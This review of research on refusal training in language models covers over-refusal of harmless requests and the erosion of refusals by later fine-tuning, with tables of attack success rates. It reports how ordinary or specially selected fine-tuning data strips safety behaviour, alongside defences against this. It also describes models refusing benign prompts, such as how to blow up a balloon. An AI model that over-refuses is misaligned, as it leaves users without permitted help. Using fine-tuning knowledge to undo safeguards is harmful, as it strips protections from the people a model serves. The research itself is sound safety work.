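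The harmfulness scores came from two automatic graders, the one described earlier and OpenAI's content moderation tool. OpenAI also made the model that wrote the safe answers, and the researchers acknowledged that this could bias the tool in their favour. But two of the researchers also compared answers without knowing which version wrote each one, and they too found the safety-tuned versions safer.

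Adding safety examples did not clearly lower performance on standard tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16 percent with no safety examples and 77.09 percent with 2,000. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests was 30 percent without them and 33 percent with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error. On ordinary requests, one automatic grader chose responses from the version without safety examples slightly more often, at a rate close to chance.

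### What the study leaves open about compliance

A model tuned on Alpaca gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 harmful instructions. The researchers did not test LLaMA before tuning it, so this result doesn't show how much tuning raised compliance.

In the 2024 tests of base models, LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. After tuning on Alpaca, the same model can't have refused more than 6 of the 50 instructions here, which suggests that tuning removed most of its refusals. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different requests and prompts, and some of the base model's refusals were only statements that it didn't know how to help. The base model's rate of harmful answers is also unknown, since it may often have rambled when it didn't refuse.

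A model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the main experiment isn't direct evidence about hand-written ones. The paper's appendix has a little such evidence from a test of Guanaco, a version of LLaMA tuned on some of the conversations that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. Guanaco gave 24 unsafe answers out of 50. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that some of the volunteers' answers must have been safety examples. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then explained how to do it anyway.

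Part of the difference may come from Guanaco's prompt, which introduced the assistant as helpful and polite. A similar introduction had a large effect on the base model Pythia. Still, people who write demonstrations sometimes refuse, so a hand-written collection can teach refusal even if nobody planned it.

### How narrowly the models learned to refuse

Two side results suggest that a model's refusals depend heavily on how someone words a request.

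The researchers turned some of their hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion. Even the version trained without safety examples tended to disagree when asked whether it thought violence against women was "a migrants issue", but it complied when told to write a reason why it was. The researchers saw this as a problem with the consistency of the model's beliefs.

A simpler explanation is that the model did as it was asked both times. It could answer the opinion question by saying "no", but it could reject the claim in the instruction only by refusing the task. On this reading, the model could already tell that the claim was objectionable, but its tuning had not taught it to decline a task for that reason. The evidence is limited because most of the opinion questions began with "Do you think that", which may itself make a "no" more likely.

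In the other experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the safety examples. One set kept the original questions, another used the rewritten instructions, and a third was half of each. Models trained on the questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten instructions. The mixed set worked about as well as the rewritten instructions alone.

Some of the protection carried over, since the models trained on questions still had low harmfulness scores. But if they had simply learned to refuse requests for help with burglary, it shouldn't have mattered whether the request was a question or a command. Alpaca may have made the problem worse because its requests are largely commands. A model whose safety examples are all questions is therefore trained on thousands of commands followed by help and few, if any, followed by a refusal.

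Models also copy the style of the refusals in their training data. MPT-7B-Chat was trained partly on conversations that Anthropic had collected for preference training. It often answered malicious instructions with "I'm not sure what you're asking" or a request to rephrase, both common in that data. Its responses to these instructions scored 1.65 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA 7B trained with 500 safety examples.

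### Over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues checked whether the models refused too much by giving them 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of requests that resemble harmful ones. Some use a dangerous word in another sense, as in "Where can I shoot a photo?" Others have a harmless target, such as weeds that someone wants to kill. LLaMA 7B refused more of these prompts as the number of safety examples grew, and with 2,000 examples it refused more than half.

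In the earlier softmax example, safety examples raised the score for refusing only on harmful requests. In practice, some of the increase spreads to requests that look similar. Suppose that nearly every training request containing "kill" ends in a refusal. A model can lower its loss by refusing whenever the word appears, and nothing in the data penalises that shortcut. A few demonstrations that explain how to kill weeds would penalise it, and the researchers suspected that the lack of such examples was one cause of the over-refusal.

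Adding enough refusal examples to make a model safer can therefore also make it less useful. At 2,000 examples, refusals made up only about 9 percent of the training data, and the standard benchmarks, whose questions rarely sound dangerous, did not show a problem.

### How the wording of a refusal affects over-refusal

The cause may lie partly in how the refusals begin. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim took 256 of the safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues and split each answer into a refusal sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that," and an explanation, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties.

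They tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca demonstrations and one of three versions of the safety examples. These are the shares of harmless XSTest requests that each model then answered properly:

| Base model | Refusal sentence only | Refusal sentence, then explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56% | 49% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 44% | 68% |
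| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 37% | 65% |

Dropping the refusal sentence greatly reduced over-refusal in all four models. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full refusals replied that it was sorry but could not help with anything that might cause harm. The model trained on explanations gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on explanations replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and gave no help.

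The change made the models only slightly less safe. On two lists of direct harmful requests, no model in the table complied more than 6 percent of the time. Models trained only on explanations did slightly worse on one list. But when GPT-5.1 judged the answers instead of Llama 3.3 70B, they differed from the models trained on full refusals by at most three percentage points, and neither group did consistently better.

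The table makes over-refusal look somewhat worse than a user would find it, because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. Under a looser standard, the Llama model trained on explanations answered 81 percent of XSTest requests instead of 71 percent.

Length doesn't account for the difference. The Llama model trained on explanations cut to their first sentence, which made them about as long as a refusal sentence, answered 74 percent of the requests. Moving the refusal sentence from the start of the answer to the end also helped, raising Llama's rate from 39 to 60 percent. Explanations that named the requested act worked better than those that mentioned only "this kind of behavior", with rates of 80 and 66 percent.

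#### Why a fixed opening causes trouble

When every refusal opens with the same short apology, whether the model answers or refuses depends on its first token. Any cue that predicts a refusal in the training data, even a single alarming word, can lead the model to start with the apology. A refusal is then the most likely continuation, as it was for the base version of Olmo.

Kim and Kim found evidence for this in the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. On harmful requests, the average entropy was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on full refusals, which put nearly all its probability on a single first token, and 1.11 for the one trained on explanations.

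The researchers then replaced the refusal sentence with "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation. This cut the share of harmless requests that Llama answered properly from 71 to 44 percent, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The phrase had appeared only in the safety examples, so it could mark them just as an apology does. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of a fixed one raised Llama's share of proper answers from 39 to 55 percent, but made no difference for Gemma.

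Another experiment used refusal sentences only for requests containing a chosen word. In one version, the word was "steal", so about 51 of the 256 safety examples had answers that began with a refusal sentence, and the rest had only explanations. The resulting Llama model answered 52 percent of harmless questions containing "steal", down from 64 percent. Its answers to questions about shooting did not get worse.

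That drop amounts to only six questions, since the test used 50 for each word. The result for "money" is also less clear than it looks, because Llama's rate fell from 60 to 36 percent when the refusals targeted that word and to 42 percent when they targeted any of the other words.

#### Whether more safety examples make it worse

The wording of the answers also changes what happens as a developer adds safety examples. Here are the shares of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered properly:

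| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Refusal sentence, then explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Using eight times as many examples cut the rate by two thirds when the answers were bare refusals, but hardly changed it when they were explanations alone. Results for the other models were less consistent. For example, Qwen's rate with explanations fell from 65 to 54 percent, but stayed well above its rates with the other two kinds of answer.

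These mixtures contained a much larger share of safety examples than those used in 2023. When added to 1,024 ordinary demonstrations, 256 safety examples make up a fifth of the data, and 2,048 make up two thirds. The example counts in the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable. But most answers in the 2023 collection consist of a refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and this structure probably contributed to the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found.

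### Why so few examples are enough

A likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise harm during pretraining and can already refuse, so the safety examples only have to teach it to connect the two. That should take far fewer examples than showing it everything it ought to refuse.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides good evidence that the representation behind refusal exists before safety training. The paper compared the activations of four base models with the refusal directions of the matching chat models. As in the chat models, the activations aligned closely with those directions on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. The paper concluded that safety training makes use of a representation the base models already have.

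Kim and Kim also got base models to refuse without any training. They wrote a prompt that began by telling the model to be helpful and safe, then gave five worked examples, three of them refusals of harmful requests. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 4 percent of the harmful requests on one list and 3 percent on the other. They did not report a test without the three refusals, so the introduction may account for much of the effect. But the experiment changed none of the model's parameters, so the model must already have had everything it needed to tell those requests apart from harmless ones.

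A model can also recognise harm and comply regardless. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, could label requests as harmful or harmless about as well as ordinary chat models. Yet an 8-billion-parameter version complied with 83 percent of harmful requests on average. When prompted to judge whether the request was harmful before responding, it complied with 51 percent.

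That supports the idea of a missing link, but the reminder is a weak substitute for training, since half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

If the link is what matters, the content of the safety examples should be more important than their number. In the same tests, a version trained on SafeChain still complied with 73 percent of the harmful requests. SafeChain is a set of 40,000 examples made by filtering a reasoning model's answers for safety. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used 1,000 examples in which the reasoning applies a written safety policy to the request. On their tests, the share of safe answers from an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 56 to 95 percent, while its average score on reasoning tasks fell by about one point.

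*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) likewise reports that 700 examples selected from a set of 40,000, different from SafeChain, worked about as well as the full set. The full set cut attack success rates from between 19 and 38 percent to at most 2.5 percent. Two other selection methods needed about 5,600 and 21,600 examples for similar results.

### Where the explanation falls short

The idea that refusal examples just link an existing harm detector to refusal is too simple, partly because a chat model doesn't seem to refuse by the same route as its base model. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then removed each from the chat model's activations as it processed harmful requests. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusal rate from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95 percent.

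Later training preserved the direction that separates true statements from false ones, though it substantially changed the one for refusal. A classifier trained on the base model's activations could judge whether statements were true from the chat model's activations nearly as well as a classifier trained on the chat model itself.

These results can fit with the 2024 finding if recognising harm and refusing are separate. *HARC* (2026) supports this: it describes different directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and finds that in Llama they diverge most in the late layers. The 2024 finding in base models may therefore mainly reflect recognition of harm, with refusal developing later.

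Over-refusal is a second difficulty, because a model that had linked refusal to harm alone would have no reason to refuse a question about shooting a photo. The model may detect harm crudely, by reacting to the word "shoot", but the experiments on wording suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With the same base model and the same harmful requests, changing only the answers raised the share of harmless requests that Llama handled properly from 39 to 71 percent. The base model must have had enough information to distinguish many more harmless requests from harmful ones than it did after training on full refusals.

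To see which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured the effect on each model's first token. They inspected 79 harmless XSTest requests by hand. The model trained on explanations responded mainly to meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases. The model trained on full refusals did so in 7, and in 48 it responded mainly to a word that sounded risky.

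A few hundred examples teach the model to link some feature of a request to refusal, but that feature may be harm, alarming words or the grammar of a command, depending on what best predicts a refusal in the data. Direct requests from the standard lists usually have several of these features, which helps explain why models very rarely comply with them. On four benchmarks that include less obvious and deliberately disguised requests, the Llama model trained with 256 full refusals still complied with 21 percent of requests on average.

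## Why further instruction tuning weakens refusals already learned

The effect of harmless demonstrations on refusals is easier to isolate in a finished chat model than in a base model. Developers have already trained the chat model to refuse, so it starts out complying with only a few percent of plain harmful requests. It also seldom rambles, which removes a major source of scoring errors. If it complies more often after tuning on demonstrations that contain no harmful requests or refusals, the tuning caused the increase.

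The result doesn't directly apply to base models, because a chat model's refusals come largely from safety training and may be easier or harder to lose than a base model's own. The effect on chat models still matters, because many companies tune them on examples of their own work, and most of these companies don't want to weaken the refusals.

### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat for a single pass through either Alpaca or the hand-written Dolly. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares that got a 5:

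| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation.)

The hand-written answers weakened refusals in both models, though less than Alpaca's did. Refusals consistently weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those four less thoroughly.

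A year later, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested whether Dolly also makes chat models more toxic. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, most of them sentence openings of the kind OpenAI had used with InstructGPT, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier marked as toxic:

| Model | Base version | Developer's chat version | Chat version tuned on Dolly |
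|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B (second generation) | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

After a single pass of training on Dolly, Llama 3.1 and the newer Gemma were about as toxic as their base versions, as if the training had undone most of their developers' work to reduce toxicity. The older Gemma became much more toxic than its base version. Llama 2 was the exception, since its change was too small to count as a credible difference. Two of Microsoft's Phi models also became more toxic.

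Most of these prompts didn't ask for anything, so the experiment is better evidence about unrequested harmful text than about willingness to comply. It shows that tuning on Dolly can weaken more than one effect of safety training, even though the dataset was not meant to contain toxic text.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer chat models lose their refusals too, and the losses are often larger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tuned three models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

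| Chat model | Before tuning | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 21.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 47.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% |

The last figure may be a mistake, because the paper's results for Qwen after tuning on Dolly match those for Llama 3 after one of the filtering methods to two decimal places on all three test sets. A second row also matches exactly.

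In these tests, tuning on Dolly weakened refusals more than tuning on Alpaca, the reverse of the 2023 result. This fits An and colleagues' finding that base models refused least after tuning on Dolly. Dolly may have had the larger effect because it isn't entirely harmless. One of its prompts asks for a way to trick a parent into allowing a day off school, and the answer provides one. A few such items would directly teach a model to comply, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the loss in refusals came from them.

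Refusals can also disappear much faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned two chat models on just 100 examples for five passes, then tested them on the harmful instructions from the 2023 study. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instructions' success rate rose from 6 percent to 75 percent after tuning on Alpaca and 67 percent after Dolly. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 7 percent to 64 percent after Alpaca and 74 percent after Dolly.

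Those figures come from training that adjusted every parameter. The researchers also tried LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, the same 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama's rate to 2.4 percent, while 5,000 examples raised it to 45 percent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also used LoRA. In their tests, 1,000 random Dolly examples raised Llama 3.1's success rate on HarmBench only from 9.5 to 13 percent, while 10,000 raised it to 80 percent.

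Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, but it was large enough to suggest that the training was rough. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69 to 55 percent after 100 examples and to 28 percent after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25 percent. A developer who tuned a model more carefully might well lose fewer refusals.

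Chance affects the results too. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rates shifted with the random seed and the temperature, and that repeated tests of one model varied more after tuning than before. Compliance rose substantially in every run, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. It's also unclear how much refusal training the two starting models had received, because Fraser and colleagues call them instruction-tuned but link to the base versions.

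### A general rise in compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a model tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests but has become more inclined to do whatever it is asked. On this account, the model had learned to refuse harmful requests as an exception to the habit of answering described earlier, and further tuning strengthens that habit.

They looked for this in the activations of Llama 3 8B. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmless and harmful requests, much as other researchers had computed the refusal direction, and a compliance direction from two kinds of reply:

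compliance direction = average activation on harmful answers − average activation on refusals

In the middle layers the two directions were almost perpendicular, so activations could shift a long way along one without moving along the other. After tuning, the activations on harmful requests had moved considerably towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful requests were still easy to tell apart from harmless ones.

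The result is suggestive, but the labels are slightly overstated. The compliance direction comes from comparing harmful answers with refusals, so it could partly track harmful content rather than general willingness to comply. A model's activations might also separate Alpaca's requests from harmful ones by subject matter alone, even if the model doesn't represent the latter as harmful.

Other work points to separate representations of harm and refusal. According to a summary by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, a study by Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the markers that come after it. *HARC*, discussed earlier, found different directions for the two. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can signal harm even when the model is far into a harmful answer. The signal is weak in the words of the answer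 itself, but it becomes clear when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and it gets stronger as the answer gets longer.

Guo and colleagues followed the decision through the layers of Llama 3.1. They converted the activations at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and computed a margin for the first token of the reply:

margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

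Before the harmless tuning, the margin on harmful requests became positive near the output, and the model refused. After 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. Refusals fell in the same way in the earlier softmax example.

A second test in the same paper is weak evidence about which layer caused the change. The researchers copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the tuned one, which restored 97 percent of the refusal margin, and concluded that the final layer was the main cause. But the model computes its token scores almost directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the margin no matter which layer had caused the change.

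Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tuned one copy of a model on harmful answers and treated the resulting change in its parameters as a "danger direction". They then tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured at each step how far its parameters had moved in that direction. The parameters kept moving that way, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the rapid movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed.

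So harmless and harmful tuning move the parameters partly in the same direction, as expected if both teach the model to answer. The comparison with the "safety direction", along which the model hardly moved, is less informative. The researchers made that direction with preference training and the danger direction with demonstrations, so some of the danger direction's overlap with Dolly may reflect the type of training.

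### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

Refusals may also weaken because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues. A chat model learns to open with an apology after a harmful request, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. The probabilities it assigns to tokens further into a harmful answer stay close to what they were before safety training. Ordinary demonstrations almost never open with an apology, so tuning on them makes that opening less likely, and little later in the reply would lead the model to refuse.

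Two findings fit this account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after tuning on the most damaging examples, and found that the biggest differences on harmful requests were in the first tokens of the reply. Guo and colleagues found that starting the tuned model's reply with "I'm sorry" brought back many of its refusals. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 60 to 2 percent in one Llama model, and from 86 to 35 percent in another that had been trained on fewer refusals.

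The researchers take the second finding as evidence that the model's knowledge of harm survived the tuning. They would need to test harmless requests to show this, because a similar apology made the base version of Olmo refuse those too. The remaining 35 percent is also hard to explain if everything depends on the opening.

Training can make refusals go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that suppressed unsafe text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training. It became harder to get the models to continue a harmful answer that had already begun, but that is a different problem from keeping refusals through further tuning.

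### Forgetting a formulaic behaviour

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that refusals weaken because they often rely on a stock phrase with little connection to the user's request, which a model learns quickly and loses just as quickly. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to a set of harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening on ordinary instructions accounted for about 1 percent of replies.

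To test the first half of this, they trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated but fluent sentence, or a response specific to the request. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, in roughly 100 steps, and also gave them in response to new harmful requests. On matched requests, the gradient size was 59 for the fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7 for natural responses, so the stock phrases required a much larger change to the model.

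For the second half, they tuned three base models on 9,000 harmless demonstrations and 1,000 safety examples, varying the kind of safe answer. They then tuned each model on 10,000 more harmless demonstrations. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after that last step:

| Safe answers in training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
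| Fixed refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% | 42% → 80% |
| A chat model's usual responses | 47% → 64% | 18% → 73% | 38% → 69% |
| Responses that analyse the harm | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% | 35% → 61% |

Models that had learned to analyse the harm finished safest in Qwen, Mistral and Llama, but much of their advantage existed before the harmless tuning began. During that tuning, their share of harmful responses rose by 30 points in Qwen, compared with 26 for models trained on fixed refusals, and by 60 points in Mistral, compared with 63. Their safety clearly lasted better only in Llama, where the rise was 26 points compared with 38. The experiment is good evidence for using better safety examples, but weaker evidence that forgetting causes the loss of safety.

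Guo and colleagues found some support for this without setting out to test it. Before the harmless tuning, they gave some of their chat models 256 extra refusals, which made the models look safer in testing by bringing the success rate of harmful requests down to zero. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, those models complied slightly more often than models without the extra refusals, in every combination of model and dataset.

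### A damaging subset of harmless-looking examples

The loss might also come from a small part of the data. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study by He and colleagues found that training on 100 selected harmless examples raised a chat model's attack success rate above 70 percent, while training on 100 random ones raised it to 13 percent. The selected examples all had gradients that resembled those from harmful answers more than those from refusals.

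Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to the whole of Tülu 3, nearly 940,000 examples. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of known unsafe answers, removed the top 20 percent, and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model pick out the 20 percent that read as least safe. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Judge's choices removed | Gradient choices removed |
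|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing text that looked unsafe had almost no effect, so how an example reads is a poor guide to its effect on the model. Even the better filter removed only a modest part of the problem. The rates also come from tests with jailbreak attacks, which disguise or alter a request to get past refusals, so they don't show how the model would respond to a plain request. Tülu 3 contains safety examples as well, so these results don't isolate the effect of harmless data on refusals.

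Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that the harm comes from a distinct subset of examples. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have conflicted least with safety. After training on these examples, Llama still complied with between 53 and 71 percent of harmful requests. The rate was lower than with random examples in five of six comparisons and higher in the sixth.

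Researchers also disagree about what the dangerous examples look like. He and colleagues found many lists and maths questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found long answers to open-ended questions. Reddy and colleagues found failed program runs, arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks, which they present only as patterns. If a well-defined subset were responsible, the three methods' findings should have overlapped more. Wang and colleagues score every example on a continuous scale, which seems closer to the truth because most examples probably do a little damage and some do a lot.

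### Results that separate the explanations

These accounts overlap, since a model could become more compliant by losing a formulaic opening, and some examples could speed this up. But they lead to different predictions in a few cases, some of which researchers have tested.

If refusals fade only because the model is learning something else, any new task should weaken them. If they fade because the model is getting used to complying, tasks with short, fixed answers should weaken them much less than open-ended requests do. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets with definite answers, such as true-or-false questions and sentence completion, and concluded that people who train on such data in the usual way are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

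*DataShield* reports a stronger version of the same result. Its method scores each training example by how far tuning on it is expected to push the model along the compliance direction. The lowest-scoring examples in Dolly were mostly classification, extracting facts from a passage and answering questions about a supplied text. In five of six cases, tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples made the model safer on HarmBench than it was before. For instance, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 9.5 to 1.5 percent after tuning on the low-scoring Dolly examples.

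This is the best evidence for the compliance explanation, because forgetting alone doesn't explain why refusals would improve. It isn't conclusive, because a model trained on very short answers may give replies too brief to do harm, and a judge would count those as safe. Fraser and colleagues also cite a study that conflicts with the result for one of the seven collections, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In that study, training on GSM8K weakened Llama 2's refusals.

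Fraser and colleagues kept the requests from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama 3.2 1B, then tuned that same model on them. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly requests it fell. This seems to favour forgetting, because the new answers complied with requests just as Dolly's do, so compliance in the data can't be enough to cause the damage. But the result is consistent with both explanations, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so they produce small gradients and hardly change it in any direction.

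Models can relearn refusals quickly, but this too is ambiguous evidence that the old refusals survived. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero in models that had lost their refusals after 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues showed that a model can learn to answer harmful requests with any fixed sentence about as easily, so fast relearning shows only that the model can still tell which requests are harmful, or at least which ones look harmful.

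The first-token explanation did badly in its one direct test. If refusals are fragile because they depend on the opening of a reply, models that have learned to refuse later in a reply should keep more of their refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained versions of their models to return to a safe response after an unsafe start. After further tuning on harmless data, these versions gave more harmful answers than the ordinary ones in eight of nine comparisons. The researchers still credit the method with better retention because the share of harmful answers rose less, but this was mainly because many of these models already had a high share before the harmless tuning.

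### Defences and how well they work

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the new data. Qi and colleagues added safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues to the Alpaca dataset, then tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The share of fully harmful answers was 5.5 percent before tuning and 31.8 percent after tuning on Alpaca alone. It was 21.8 percent with 250 safety examples, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000. The examples prevented less than half of the increase, and adding more than 250 made little difference.

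Safety examples seem to work much better when they match the rest of the data in format and style. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite each safety example to match the user's own data. On data deliberately reworded to weaken refusals, this kept the attack success rate below 1 percent on one list of harmful instructions, while other ways of mixing in safety data left it between 5 and 84 percent. This agrees with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that refusals learned from questions carried over imperfectly to commands.

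Developers can also screen the data before training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed the 20 percent of examples with the highest compliance scores and tuned on the remaining 8,000. With Alpaca, this lowered the HarmBench success rates to between 5.5 and 14.5 percent, within about six points of the original models. With Dolly, the rates were still between 37.5 and 56.5 percent. Scoring is fast, taking half an hour for 10,000 examples on one graphics processor, but a fixed cut of 20 percent is too small when most of a dataset contributes to the damage.

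Some defences change the training instead. LoRA protected Guo and colleagues' models well when they were tuned on 100 examples, but poorly at 5,000. A method that steers training towards parameter values where small changes matter less also became less protective with more examples, and it was weaker than LoRA even at 100. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a modified loss that keeps the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response close to their original values during tuning.

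Restoring refusals afterwards may take the least effort, because it needed so few examples. But a model that refused everything would also have a success rate of zero, so anyone who repairs a model this way needs to test it on harmless requests too.

Screening can remove useful training examples, and the success rates don't reflect this loss. The examples that *DataShield*'s method removes first tend to be long answers to open-ended questions, which are often what a developer wants the model to learn to write.

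## Whether cleaning the pretraining data prevents harmful compliance

The defences described so far start with a model that has already learned from harmful web pages. Developers can also remove, rewrite or label such pages before pretraining. In experiments, removal has worked well against specific knowledge, such as facts relevant to biological weapons. It has done much less to make models unwilling to help with harmful requests, and most of the progress on that problem came from text that researchers added.

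Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal information and "not safe for work" content among the material its developers filtered, and says they left filters for individual harms to future models. A filter like that could miss most advice on committing crimes.

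### Removal compared with rewriting

*Safety Pretraining* compares removal with several alternatives. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included educational web pages, and used classifiers to score the pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. They then made new training text out of the harmful ones:

- A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explain the danger. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
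- Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- Those dialogues in turn became articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

They also inserted a warning token, or harm tag, at random points in harmful text, so that the model would learn to expect the tag near such text. Their method for generating replies, SafeBeam, uses this tag. It develops several partial replies at once, and at each step it drops the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag.

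The paper's main result is that treating the pretraining data cut the attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, measured after two rounds of tuning. The first round used ordinary conversations and safety examples, and the gap appeared only after the second, which used the school maths problems in GSM8K. The researchers describe all the rates after the first round as near zero, though they also say that the second round nearly quadrupled the rate for the model pretrained on untreated data, which implies that it started closer to 10 percent. The experiment therefore shows that the treated data helped refusals survive further harmless tuning, but not how these models would respond to harmful requests after instruction tuning without safety examples.

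The researchers also built up the treatment one step at a time. These are the attack success rates after the maths tuning:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | about 8% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the result slightly worse. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the five-point difference between the two pretraining runs could be partly due to chance.

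Adding treated text brings a much larger improvement. By the paper's own figures, the rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5 and the moral education step by 5.1, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from restoring subjects that the filter had removed, regardless of how the new text treats them.

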